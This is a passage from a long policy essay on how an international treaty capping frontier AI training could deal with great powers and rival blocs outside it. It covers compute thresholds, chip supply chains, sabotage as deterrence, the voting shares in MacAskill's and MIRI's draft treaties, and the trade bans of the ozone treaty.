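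Russia talks mostly about access and markets, and little about dangerous AI. Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister responsible for AI, said Russia was one of the few countries with its own large language models and supported transparent rules for new technology, according to 72news.ru. He expected membership of WAICO to help sell Russian AI abroad. One would expect these remarks from a country that wants a role in making the rules and customers for its AI, but they don't indicate whether Moscow would accept a cap on training runs. Russia has less to lose from a cap than the United States or China because it is further from the frontier, but it might still demand large concessions in return for signing.

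India's position on binding international limits is the least clear. Its national guidelines, published in November 2025, included "innovation over restraint" among seven principles and did not recommend a general AI law for now. India has also long refused to join arms-control treaties that let the first members keep privileges. Its membership of Pax Silica shows that it wants secure supply chains and closer ties with Washington, but not that it would follow the United States into a treaty that capped Indian AI while India was still catching up.

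### A third programme

Researchers at the University of Oxford have proposed that what they call "bridge powers", capable countries other than the United States and China, develop advanced AI together. By pooling money, computing facilities and researchers, these countries could develop systems that none of them could build alone, and they would depend less on models that a foreign government might cut off. The American controls of June 2026 strengthen that argument.

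These countries would also carry more weight in treaty negotiations. A country with no advanced AI programme has little to give up, and the two leaders can largely ignore it. A group with a serious joint programme could offer to stop if the leaders did. It could also host inspectors whom Washington and Beijing both find easier to accept than each other's.

The group would have to build a frontier programme before it had much bargaining power. Until then it would be another competitor in the race, and its members might not want to stop once they had spent the money. They would probably also need American-designed chips. Many of the obvious candidates, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, already belong to Pax Silica, and Washington could treat their joint programme as one more duplicative initiative.

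A bridge-power programme could support a treaty if its members accepted inspection and limits from the start. If they joined forces mainly to catch up with the United States and China, the programme could become a rival bloc of states that would all describe themselves as moderates.

### Whether these are rival blocs

No AI stewardship treaty exists, so none of these groups is a rival bloc in the sense of opposing one. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is binding, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not cap the most capable systems. WAICO and Pax Silica compete with each other for partners, influence and sales, but their rivalry is fairly weak evidence of how either would respond to limits that nobody has proposed to it.

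China proposed WAICO five months before Pax Silica existed, so WAICO did not begin as a response to it. The Soviet Union, by contrast, created Comecon and Intersputnik in response to Western schemes that were already under way. WAICO and Pax Silica also offer different things, so a government that wants its minerals in American supply chains and its civil servants on Chinese training courses has sensible reasons to work with both.

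How these groupings develop would depend on who founded a treaty. Five of MacAskill's nine proposed founders also founded Pax Silica: the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and South Korea. If they built AGI together and banned everyone else from doing so, China would already have an organisation with a headquarters and 38 signatories, including Russia, whereas it had to start the lunar research station from nothing. The organisation's members could not supply many advanced chips, but some could provide electricity, minerals or sites for data centres.

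Under MIRI's proposal, China and the United States, which lead the two groups, would both be in the treaty. Russia belongs to the Chinese-led group and India to the American-led one, so neither has an AI grouping of its own to turn against the treaty's founders. The two groups now compete for members, but they could help recruit countries to the treaty, with Beijing approaching WAICO's members and Washington approaching Pax Silica's. This would be harder if the two governments had spent the previous few years telling those countries to choose between them.

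## How a rival bloc would defeat limits on AI development

A rival bloc could harm a treaty most directly by training the models that the members have agreed not to train. Members would also lose researchers and customers to the bloc and begin to wonder why they were holding back. MIRI has listed the problems that states outside its proposed treaty could cause, and it uses North Korea and Iran as examples of how to handle such states. Most of these problems are worse when the outsider is a great power.

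### The limits and how fast an outsider could pass them

MIRI's draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Developers would have to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve it. The draft would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, and more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

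These limits are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation as the ban would allow, according to Scher and colleagues. By 2025, about 30 models had been trained with more than ten times the limit.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision the draft uses for counting, but training never keeps a chip fully busy. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the time needed is:

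seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

| H100-equivalent chips | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins) | 10^24 FLOP (ban begins) | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 290 days |

Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and busier chips, so they estimate that 16 chips would reach the limit in two years instead of five. Either wait would discourage a hobbyist or a small laboratory. A great power with 100,000 chips could pass the limit in a working day and finish a training run a thousand times the limit in less than a year.

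Huawei already has a data centre close to that size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Huawei Horinger* that the company's site in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's Ascend chips, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. Epoch expects it to reach 141,000 by early 2028, enough for a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about seven months. Yet the site has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

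### Which outside powers have enough chips

In *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026), the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that China had access to computing power equal to 2.8 million H100s, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 0.90 million of this came from Chinese manufacturers, 0.46 million from legal imports, 0.45 million from smuggling and 1.03 million from rented capacity in data centres abroad. A second writer estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need and reached almost the same total, though ChinaTalk warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

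Treaty members could cut off the chips China rents, at least those on their own territory. That would leave China with about 1.8 million, enough for eighteen clusters of 100,000 if it could gather and connect them. Many are in use or scattered among different owners, and training on a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips is awkward. But China would need only one such cluster to far exceed the treaty's limits.

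Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves roughly 18% for Russia, India, Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and everyone else. ChinaTalk puts the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents, so a cluster of 100,000 would be half a percent of it. A rich country without a chip industry could plausibly buy that many before a treaty stopped the sales.

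If the United States stayed out, a treaty among the other powers would leave most of the world's AI computing power unregulated, because only the US government could make the American companies that own it stop developing AI. Five of these companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the computing power that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Under a treaty that the United States obeyed and China did not, the number of unmonitored chips China had would matter more than how far it trailed the United States, because the United States would not be using its lead. American officials often treat that lead as reassuring, and in a race it may be.

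### When the outsider can make its own chips

MIRI's plan relies on the bottlenecks at TSMC, which makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML, whose extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the smallest circuits. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate that market. Under the draft, members would generally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties.

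Under these rules, an outsider that could not make advanced chips, such as Russia or India, would see its chips wear out or become obsolete within several years and could replace them only by smuggling. MIRI presents this as a strength of the plan, but it is also a danger, because a government that expects to lose its computing power has a reason to use it at once. Smuggling could also be substantial. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, despite American export controls. A treaty that tracked every chip from the factory should prevent more smuggling than those controls have.

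China has part of its own chip supply chain. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, makes Huawei's Ascend 950PR without EUV machines, but gets many fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Analysts think China needs at least ten years to match today's EUV machines, and the most pessimistic say fifty, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

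Memory is the tighter limit for now. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company makes high-bandwidth memory in volume, and that Huawei does not name the supplier of the memory it ships. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. By then, Nvidia should also get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two 2028 ratios puts Huawei's computing output from domestic memory at about 1% of Nvidia's.

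Huawei is in a terrible position to compete with Nvidia, but it might still make enough chips for a rival bloc to break a treaty. It expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, according to the Taiwanese summary. Even if they were all as weak as the older Ascend 910B, which is equivalent to about a third of an H100 by ChinaTalk's figures, they would add up to 500,000 H100-equivalents in a year. Chinese chips also have poor software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* concludes that this makes training on them more expensive but does not prevent it.

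China would have few chips to spare for a bloc, because Huawei cannot meet domestic demand from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. China could instead keep its chips at home and let its partners use them online, much as Chinese companies now rent foreign data centres. The shortage may also end. Chinese manufacturers plan to raise production of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, expects the bottleneck to ease considerably in about five years. Chipmakers often miss such targets, but if China meets this one, it could stay outside a treaty signed in the early 2030s and supply chips to its partners as well as itself.

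American chip controls have given China a strong reason to make its own. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang reportedly told large Chinese AI companies that anyone who refused to use domestic chips was a traitor. A treaty that cut China off completely would strengthen his argument. China would also keep any chips the treaty's founders had sold it before signing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

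### Researchers, methods and cheaper services

The draft forbids members and their citizens from funding, hosting, teaching or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere. MIRI wants researchers to risk arrest if they move abroad to do such work, and would offer safer jobs to those who stay. This could work well against a poor country that few people want to live in. But China or the United States could offer researchers high salaries, large computing budgets and protection from extradition, and many researchers would be returning to their home country.

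Few researchers would have to move to the rival bloc. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers. They quote David Luan, the former head of an Amazon AI laboratory, as saying there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant amount of computing power. Companies could follow the researchers, or quietly sponsor work in the bloc while keeping their headquarters in a state that belongs to the treaty.

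Methods developed in the bloc could also undermine the treaty's limits within member states. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability continues to fall threefold each year. After three years, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need about 3.7 × 10^22. If the bloc published its methods, someone in a member state could train that model on 16 unmonitored chips in about 67 days instead of five years. MIRI says it would take "many years" for a rogue state with little computing power to cancel out the coalition's advantage, but a great power would have enough to test new ideas much faster.

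Companies in the bloc could also sell AI services more cheaply, because they would not pay for inspections or wait for approval. MIRI expects companies in treaty countries to lobby against the treaty as they lose business, and proposes that members ban imports of AI services from countries outside it. A small country's companies might not survive losing those markets, but Chinese companies have a huge home market and could also sell to the rest of the bloc.

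Import bans would do little against open-weight models. If the bloc released a model more capable than any the treaty allowed, people in member states could run it without training anything. Scher and colleagues designed their controls mainly around training, and say that policing the use of models would take more invasive measures. A single release could therefore leave members to choose between monitoring their own citizens much more closely and keeping a limit that no longer protected them.

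Monitoring may be one problem that is no worse when the country outside the treaty is a great power. MIRI worries that the cost of monitoring non-parties will discourage small countries from joining. But the United States and China already spend heavily on spying on other great powers and would do so without a treaty.

### Military fear and the members' own withdrawal

AI systems can be useful in war without being superintelligent. If the bloc's models kept getting better at finding flaws in software or picking out targets in satellite images while the members' models did not improve, the members' defence ministries would soon object to the limits. The members also couldn't demand an inspection of the bloc, because the draft treaty's inspections apply only on the territory of states that have joined, so they would have to rely on satellites, spies and defectors.

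Such intelligence can badly overstate a threat. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, although the United States was ahead. A rumour that the outsider was close to superintelligence could put as much pressure on the treaty as a real programme.

The draft lets a member withdraw when extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and a rival's AI programme would be an obvious example. The member must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. These conditions make sense as a safeguard against a member leaving to build superintelligence, but a member leaving to catch up with the bloc would also have to give up the machines it needed. It would be more tempted to cheat while still a member, or to persuade the others to raise the limits. The United States and China could raise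 them by agreement between themselves, since the draft lets the Executive Council amend the treaty by consensus.

The founders would have some time to wait for firm evidence before doing either. If they together had a million monitored H100s, they could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 29 days, a tenth of the time an outsider with 100,000 would need. But their research would have stopped years earlier, so they might need more computation to get the same result. The outsider would also know about the founders' chips and could see them as a reason to hurry.

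Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of someone else's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. MIRI thinks other states would probably try sabotage first, but might join the race if they had their own computing hardware and doubted that sabotage would work.

### Protective actions against a nuclear-armed state

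Article XII of the draft lets members act when they have credible evidence that any state, member or not, is trying to build superintelligence. They would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, they could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions": cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. Members would have to keep the action proportionate, explain it publicly and stop once the threat had gone. The Executive Council would review it, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

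Several of these steps would fail against a great power. China, Russia, France, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto Security Council action. Only treaty members would judge whether a strike was proportionate, so the safeguards would offer little reassurance to the target country. The legal basis is also weak, because the draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how far it permits a state to strike first.

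The trigger could also be much too sensitive. Under the draft, members are to assume that unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. An outside power that had never accepted those limits might train an ordinary commercial model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 and, on a strict reading, give the members grounds to act. They would probably not bomb a data centre for training such a model, but the outside power would have only their good judgement to rely on.

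Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. When North Korea left the NPT and then tested a bomb in 2006, other countries responded with sanctions, which did not stop its programme. These precedents suggest that governments use force against weapons programmes mainly before the other side has a bomb, and the United States, China, Russia and India all have nuclear weapons already.

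A strike on a nuclear power's data centre could escalate even if the attackers meant to hit nothing else. The target's leaders would have minutes to decide whether the missiles were heading for computers or for their nuclear forces. A cyberattack carries a similar risk if the military uses the same networks. The target could also retaliate against the treaty members' data centres, which would be easier to find because the treaty would have concentrated their chips in a limited number of registered sites.

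### Whether the threat of sabotage deters

The case for making these threats is that members may never have to carry them out. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power holds back because it expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt at dominance. Scher and colleagues likewise want Article XII to be explicit so that every government knows the consequences of racing. The threats can deter an outsider that doesn't believe the members would risk nuclear war, as long as it doubts that a 290-day training run would survive repeated cyberattacks, power failures and faulty parts.

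Sabotage is most convincing as a deterrent to very large projects. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. A hidden cluster just below that size would need about eight years for a run of 10^27 FLOP, though an outsider might shorten this by linking several sites. The same cluster could pass 10^24 FLOP, where the treaty's ban begins, in three days, before anyone had time to plan an operation against it. Sabotage might therefore deter a race to superintelligence without making the outsider obey the treaty's limits.

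Threatening to attack non-members could also create the bloc that the threat is supposed to prevent. If Walt is right that states ally against whoever threatens them, a treaty that authorised such attacks would help an outside power find partners. That power could offer them air defences and help against hackers, and in return they could host some of its data centres. Treaty members would then have to attack several countries to stop one programme. Governments that cared little about AI might join the bloc just because they disliked the precedent.

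Sabotage also tends to delay a programme rather than end it. Iran still had a nuclear programme fifteen years after Stuxnet, when Israel and the United States bombed it. A few years' delay could be very valuable if the members used it to negotiate, but a great power would probably use that time to bury its data centres and replace foreign parts.

Scher and colleagues concede that a treaty could leave the threat implicit, as similar agreements often do. They prefer to write it down, partly because a written rule can limit when members use force. An explicit threat may be the better choice when the outsider is a small state. But a nuclear-armed outsider would assume that sabotage was possible whatever the treaty said, and omitting the threat would at least leave that government without a clause to show potential allies.

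## What an accession offer contains

Threats work badly against a nuclear-armed power, so the members of an AI treaty would have to give it reasons to join. Their offer can include a seat and votes, access to models and chips, a share of profits, security guarantees, time to adjust, and a promise to renegotiate the terms later. They can also offer good standing, a status that gives a non-party some benefits for observing the treaty's central limits.

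These parts address different motives for leading a rival bloc. Votes matter most to a government that resents rules it had no part in writing. Profits and access to AI compensate a government for what it might have gained by racing, and being able to buy chips from members reduces its need to build its own supply chain. A government that fears the founders will want security guarantees, which money and a minority of the votes cannot replace. A transition period lets its companies and armed forces adjust gradually. A government that expects to be much stronger in ten years will care about renegotiation, because otherwise joining would fix its share at today's level. Good standing suits a government that could accept limits but not junior membership.

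### Votes in MacAskill's draft

MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" includes a draft treaty with exact shares, though he says in his note for Forethought that he is sure many of the specifics are wrong. Members receive equity for investing in the project and vote according to how much they hold.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
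| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers | 23% |

Countries in good standing divide half of their 10% equally and the other half by population. Companies can buy some of the last 23%, but their shares carry no votes.

Most questions need only a simple majority, so the United States can settle them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the vote. These include which company builds the AI, when to deploy a model, whether to turn away a willing applicant, whether a non-member is in good standing, and whether to amend the treaty. The founders together hold 67%, just over two-thirds, so they could make any of these decisions without outside votes.

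If China joined and bought all 23%, it would also get about 0.9% from the reserved equity, because it has about 17% of the world's people. Its total would be about 24%. Blocking a major decision takes more than a third of the votes. China and all the other countries outside the founding group would have 33% between them, so they would still need at least one founder to vote with them. Founders holding another third of a point would be enough. Without the other outside countries, China would need founders holding about 9.4 of the 15 points that belong to America's partners.

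The American position could be even stronger at the start. The project would sell the 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs. If only shares with a voting owner counted, the United States would have 52 of the first 77 points, or 67.5%, and could take major decisions alone. The same would happen if companies bought the whole 23%. The draft does not settle how to count unsold and non-voting shares.

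The main text of MacAskill's note also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to any major decision. The appendix with the draft treaty omits this rule, and the omission matters a great deal to a country like Japan or Germany. Without the rule, the United States and a China with 24% could together outvote the other eight founders on anything. The rule would require them to win over five of those eight for a major decision. Neither version protects China, which is not a founder.

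### What the shares would cost

China would have to pay for nearly all of its 24% share. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue, and 23% of such a run would cost $230 billion. He would also like the project to fund runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

In the earlier payoff model, a sceptical government valued leading a rival bloc at 17.4. Joining for 24% of the prize would be worth 22.8 before the government paid for its shares, so it would buy them only if they cost less than 5.4 on the same scale. They might well cost that little if AGI earned many times what it cost to build. A government that doubted AGI would earn that much would think it was being asked to pay a very large sum for a minority of the votes.

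The draft also does not reserve the 23% for China. Other countries can buy it, and so can companies worth more than $1 trillion, including several American ones. A power that hesitated for a few years could find little left to buy. The founders could easily fix this by reserving a block of shares for a named power until a set date, which would also give that power a reason to decide by then.

### Good standing and the trade cut-off

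To be in good standing, a country must verifiably not have tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft, without the project's permission. It must also not have carried out cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return, it receives part of the profits, paid access to models the project has released, trade in AI products, and a fair share of any newly valuable resources. Members also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Full members can also vote and buy advanced chips.

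The money would mean more to a small country than to a great power. Russia has less than 2% of the world's population, so its reserved share would be about 0.11% of the equity. India would get the largest share, about 0.9%. That is just below the 1% of investment a country needs for a seat on the board, and equity received as a gift might not count towards that 1%.

The condition on cyberattacks could disqualify every likely outside power. China and Russia spy on American networks, as the United States does on theirs, and the draft does not specify whether espionage counts as an attack or how far back to look. The founders would decide, since they have the votes to grant or withdraw good standing. Article 37 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* offers a partial remedy. If the parties to a treaty give an outsider a right and intend it to be revocable only with the outsider's consent,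 they cannot revoke it on their own. A treaty could state that intent and list the conduct that would forfeit the right.

MacAskill would bar countries that are not in good standing from all AI-related trade, so that even governments that do not want to join would accept minimum safety standards. The penalty would apply whether an outsider stayed alone or led a bloc, which avoids the mistake of punishing only blocs. It would also grow over time, because AGI could do almost any kind of work and a ban on trading what it makes could eventually cover most goods and services. But it would hurt much less in the early years, when an outside power would be choosing whether to build its own AI.

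The cut-off would depend heavily on Taiwan, which MacAskill leaves out of the founding group as a concession to China. Taiwan could invest as "Chinese Taipei", a name Beijing already tolerates in the World Trade Organization, and might get cheaper equity in return for providing chip factories. But the founders would be asking Taiwan to stop selling chips to a large customer without giving it a founder's vote. If China still refused to join, the concession would have gained the founders nothing and weakened their position with their most important supplier.

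### Whether a great power would accept

As a member, China could buy the advanced chips now blocked by American export controls, and it would own a large stake in what might be the most valuable project in history. MacAskill's main argument for joining is that the alternative may be an American AGI in which other countries have no share. At worst, he thinks, those countries would risk total disempowerment.

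That argument works best on countries with no realistic programme of their own. India or Russia would give up fairly little by staying below 10^27 FLOP, and good standing would protect them from the trade cut-off. China would have to stop independent frontier training and rely on a project in which the United States decides most questions. None of the project's data centres would be in China, because the draft puts half the computing power in the United States and the rest in other founding countries.

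MacAskill tells American readers that the plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI" through a monopoly it largely controls, and China's leaders can read this too. He defends the American majority as necessary to get Washington to take part. He may be right, but that majority makes a Chinese refusal likely for as long as China has a serious chance of building AGI itself.

Giving China a veto through equity alone would be awkward, because China would need just over 33.3% and the United States would want to keep more than 50%, leaving under 17% for everyone else. A simpler option would be to leave the shares unchanged and require China's consent for a short list of decisions, such as expelling it, cutting its share or amending its security guarantees. The United States might accept this more readily than a general veto, but China would still have no say over when the project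 deployed its models.

### Seats and supervised computing in MIRI's draft

Under MIRI's draft treaty, an outside power cannot buy votes, but a seat on the Executive Council would give it far more formal power than 24% of the equity in MacAskill's proposal would. The council makes all its active decisions by consensus, and every member can veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. If the United States and China admitted Russia to the council, Russia would have the same formal power as they do.

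Each new veto would make the limits harder to tighten. When delay is dangerous, the head of the technical body can change the training limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, so one reluctant member could let it lapse. The draft also lets the council invite selected countries to take part in its debates and see sensitive information without voting. This lesser rank might satisfy a middle power, and it would give a great power a trial period before the founders had to share the veto.

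The terms would appeal less to ordinary members. A Russian laboratory would have to submit all its code and training data before a monitored run, and either the American or the Chinese inspectors could refuse permission. Russia would have no such right over American and Chinese laboratories. A power asked to accept this would probably want its own inspectors to have the same authority in the founders' countries, or at least want inspectors from neutral states.

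The draft offers supervised computing in return. Only parties may run large groups of AI chips, but the chips can remain privately owned and large data centres don't have to move. Parties can keep using existing models, and the technical body can exempt work it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even from the ban on large training runs. The draft doesn't provide for sharing profits from AGI because nobody would be building AGI.

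An accession offer also needs a timetable for late joiners. Members would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find, count and consolidate their large groups of chips. A country that joined three years later would have missed this deadline before it signed. Its accession terms would need to count the 120 days from when it joined, and possibly allow more time if its chips were scattered among many owners.

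The main advantage of MIRI's offer is that the founders stop too. A power that fears American AI more than it wants AI profits could find this offer much better than MacAskill's, even with a weaker vote, but a power that hopes to get rich from AI would find it worse.

### Buying shares in an AI company

Some benefits of joining may be available without a treaty. Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that one or more publicly traded companies develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments worldwide, including rival powers. A single country might own up to 20%. The host government, probably the American one, would regulate the company but promise not to seize it or force foreigners to sell.

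The proposal uses existing company law and stock markets, so governments could start quickly. It also gives wealthy and influential people in a rival country a personal interest in the project's success. These shareholders could have very little voting power, though. Bostrom's illustration has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and he suggests that countries might have to accept a framework for responsible AI before their citizens could buy the classes with more votes. If 1% of all shares carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one, a country with 20% of the company in one-vote shares would have 1.8% of the votes.

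Bostrom concedes that share ownership is not enough at present to make America's rivals abandon their own AI programmes. They could reasonably continue even if they trusted the United States to respect their property, because it might still refuse to sell them the most capable systems. He thinks investment might reduce the scale or urgency of their programmes, and could make them step back from the race if everyone came to see it as extremely dangerous. Shares would therefore be useful in addition to a treaty's limits, but they would not adequately replace them.

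### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Suppose an outside power has a 20% chance of winning a race for all the benefits of advanced AI, and the members offer it a guaranteed 20% of them instead. Both options give it the same share on average. Leaving aside the risk of catastrophe and any penalties, the payoff model values them equally because it assumes that all the benefits are worth exactly five times as much as a fifth of them. Most people would much prefer the guarantee, since a fifth of such enormous benefits could provide almost everything they want.

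*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, applies this reasoning to countries. If cooperation lets the world reach great abundance safely, a country could gain more from a smaller share of the total than it should expect from trying to take everything.

Economists describe the preference for certainty with a number called relative risk aversion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a value of 1.4 from American federal guidelines on cost-benefit analysis. At that value, the benefit a person gets from wealth w is:

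U(w) = −w^(−0.4)

The scale is negative, so numbers closer to zero are better. In an invented example, two powers each have a present wealth of 1, and the prize adds 100. A guaranteed 20% of the prize raises the outsider's wealth to 21, which scores −0.30. Racing with a 20% chance of winning scores 0.2 × (−0.16) + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.83. The outsider should take the guarantee, and would accept as little as 0.6% of the prize to avoid the race. The table gives the smallest guaranteed share each side would accept at different probabilities of the leader winning.

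| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader accepts | Smallest share the outsider accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 3% |
| 80% | 15% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 55% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 88% | 0.02% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

A leader with an 80% chance of winning could give away as much as 85% of the prize and still be better off than in a race. At 99% it would give away no more than 12%, and a leader certain to win has no reason in this model to share anything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists this uncertainty about who will win, a "veil of ignorance", among the opportunities that close early. It argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to speed up research dramatically.

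Everyone can see that the United States is ahead, so there is already less uncertainty about who would win. A deal could still work at the odds in the middle of the table, but overconfidence could prevent it. If each side thought it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand a 55% share, and no division could satisfy both.

The more serious objection is that the formula describes how people value their own income, while governments also compete for power. A leader who cares mainly about being stronger than a rival would see 20% against the rival's 80% as a defeat, however rich his country became. To such a government, a promise about money may matter less than a promise that nobody gets a decisive military lead.

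### Whether promises last once one side leads

A guaranteed share is worth having only if the winner eventually hands it over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that some valuable agreements never happen because one party cannot credibly commit to keeping its side, even if it wants to. In the payoff model, the sceptic would join for just under 19% of the prize. If the sceptic saw a 70% chance that the members would deliver, they would have to promise about 27%, which is more than China could obtain under MacAskill's draft.

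MacAskill wants the leaders of every founding country to have switches that can shut down the project's data centres, as a safeguard against American betrayal. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt it. He suspects Washington might refuse the switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

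All these safeguards protect the founders from the United States. China would have no switch, no part of the model and no chips to destroy, so its only protection would be the text of the treaty. The members could give China a switch, but they would worry that it might stop the whole project during a dispute. They could let China host some of the data centres, but it might seize them and leave.

Bostrom describes a compromise that could help, in which several countries would hold cryptographic keys and regularly send signed messages to the American data centres. The data centres would run only while enough messages kept arriving. If shutting them down required two-thirds of the key-holders to withhold their messages, no single country could do it. With one key, China would need allies to shut them down, but the United States would also need allies if it wanted to ignore China and its partners.

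Such devices work only while the leader needs the equipment they control. A government that secretly copied the model to another site could ignore the keys. The Netherlands and Japan can threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials only until the leader learns to make its own, which advanced AI might help it do. The promise of renegotiation has the same weakness. MacAskill's draft calls for permanent terms within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. Intelsat's founders kept a similar promise, according to Forethought's history of the organisation, but the American lead was shrinking at the time. The leader in AI might be further ahead than ever five years after AGI.

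The AI itself could enforce the bargain if its developers made it refuse to serve any single country, which MacAskill's draft gives as an example of a design constraint. But the founders could vote to change the constraint, and China would have no reliable way to check that it worked. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can say with any certainty why a current AI made a particular choice. Better methods may arrive, and AI may make treaties easier to verify and enforce, but an outside power would need to be able to check the constraint before it stopped its own programme.

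A halt requires less trust, because members can check each other's restraint while it lasts and don't have to share any gains. But it postpones the question of how to share them. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting their restrictions could be a globally monitored project to develop AI, and governments would then have to agree on who controlled it and who received the benefits.

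Until someone solves this, an outside power should value what it receives early much more than what the members promise for later. Chips, money and working models are useful even if the treaty collapses, and the members can deliver them in instalments as the newcomer meets its obligations. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund, which paid developing countries to phase out harmful chemicals, is a precedent for such payments. Early benefits might not be enough for a power as strong as China, which could reasonably insist on keeping a substantial stock of its own chips, subject to inspection. The founders would dislike this because China could break out of the treaty more quickly, but the stock would also give them a lasting reason to keep their promises.

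## Trade bans and payments that brought outsiders in: ozone and chemical weapons

The ozone treaty that set up the Multilateral Fund also banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. China and India refused to join at first, but both had joined by mid-1992. The chemical weapons treaty also limited trade with outsiders but offered them much less money. In the United States, its trade limits worked largely by alarming chemical companies.

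The earlier example of ten states shows why a trade ban and a payment work better together. Each state that holds back loses 10 but gives every state 4, itself included, so a fourth state would be 6 worse off if it joined the three founders. Suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders, and an outsider loses 1 for each member that refuses. The fourth state would lose only 3 by staying out, so it still wouldn't join. But if the founders also pay it 4, joining leaves it only 2 worse off, so it joins. Each founder pays about 1.3 and gains 4 from the newcomer's restraint. The fifth state needs a smaller payment because four members now refuse to trade with it, and once seven states have joined, the ban is enough without payment. The example leaves out members' own losses from the ban and possible retaliation by outsiders.

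### The ozone treaty's trade ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, but they destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 originally required developed countries to halve their production and use of the five main CFCs by 1998.

The treaty's original trade rules, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) as *Article 4*, required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force on 1 January 1989. Members had three years to list products containing the chemicals, and would then ban imports of those products too. They also had to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. An AI treaty that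 banned trade in products made with AI would face the same difficulty, because customs officers cannot tell whether an AI designed a pump.

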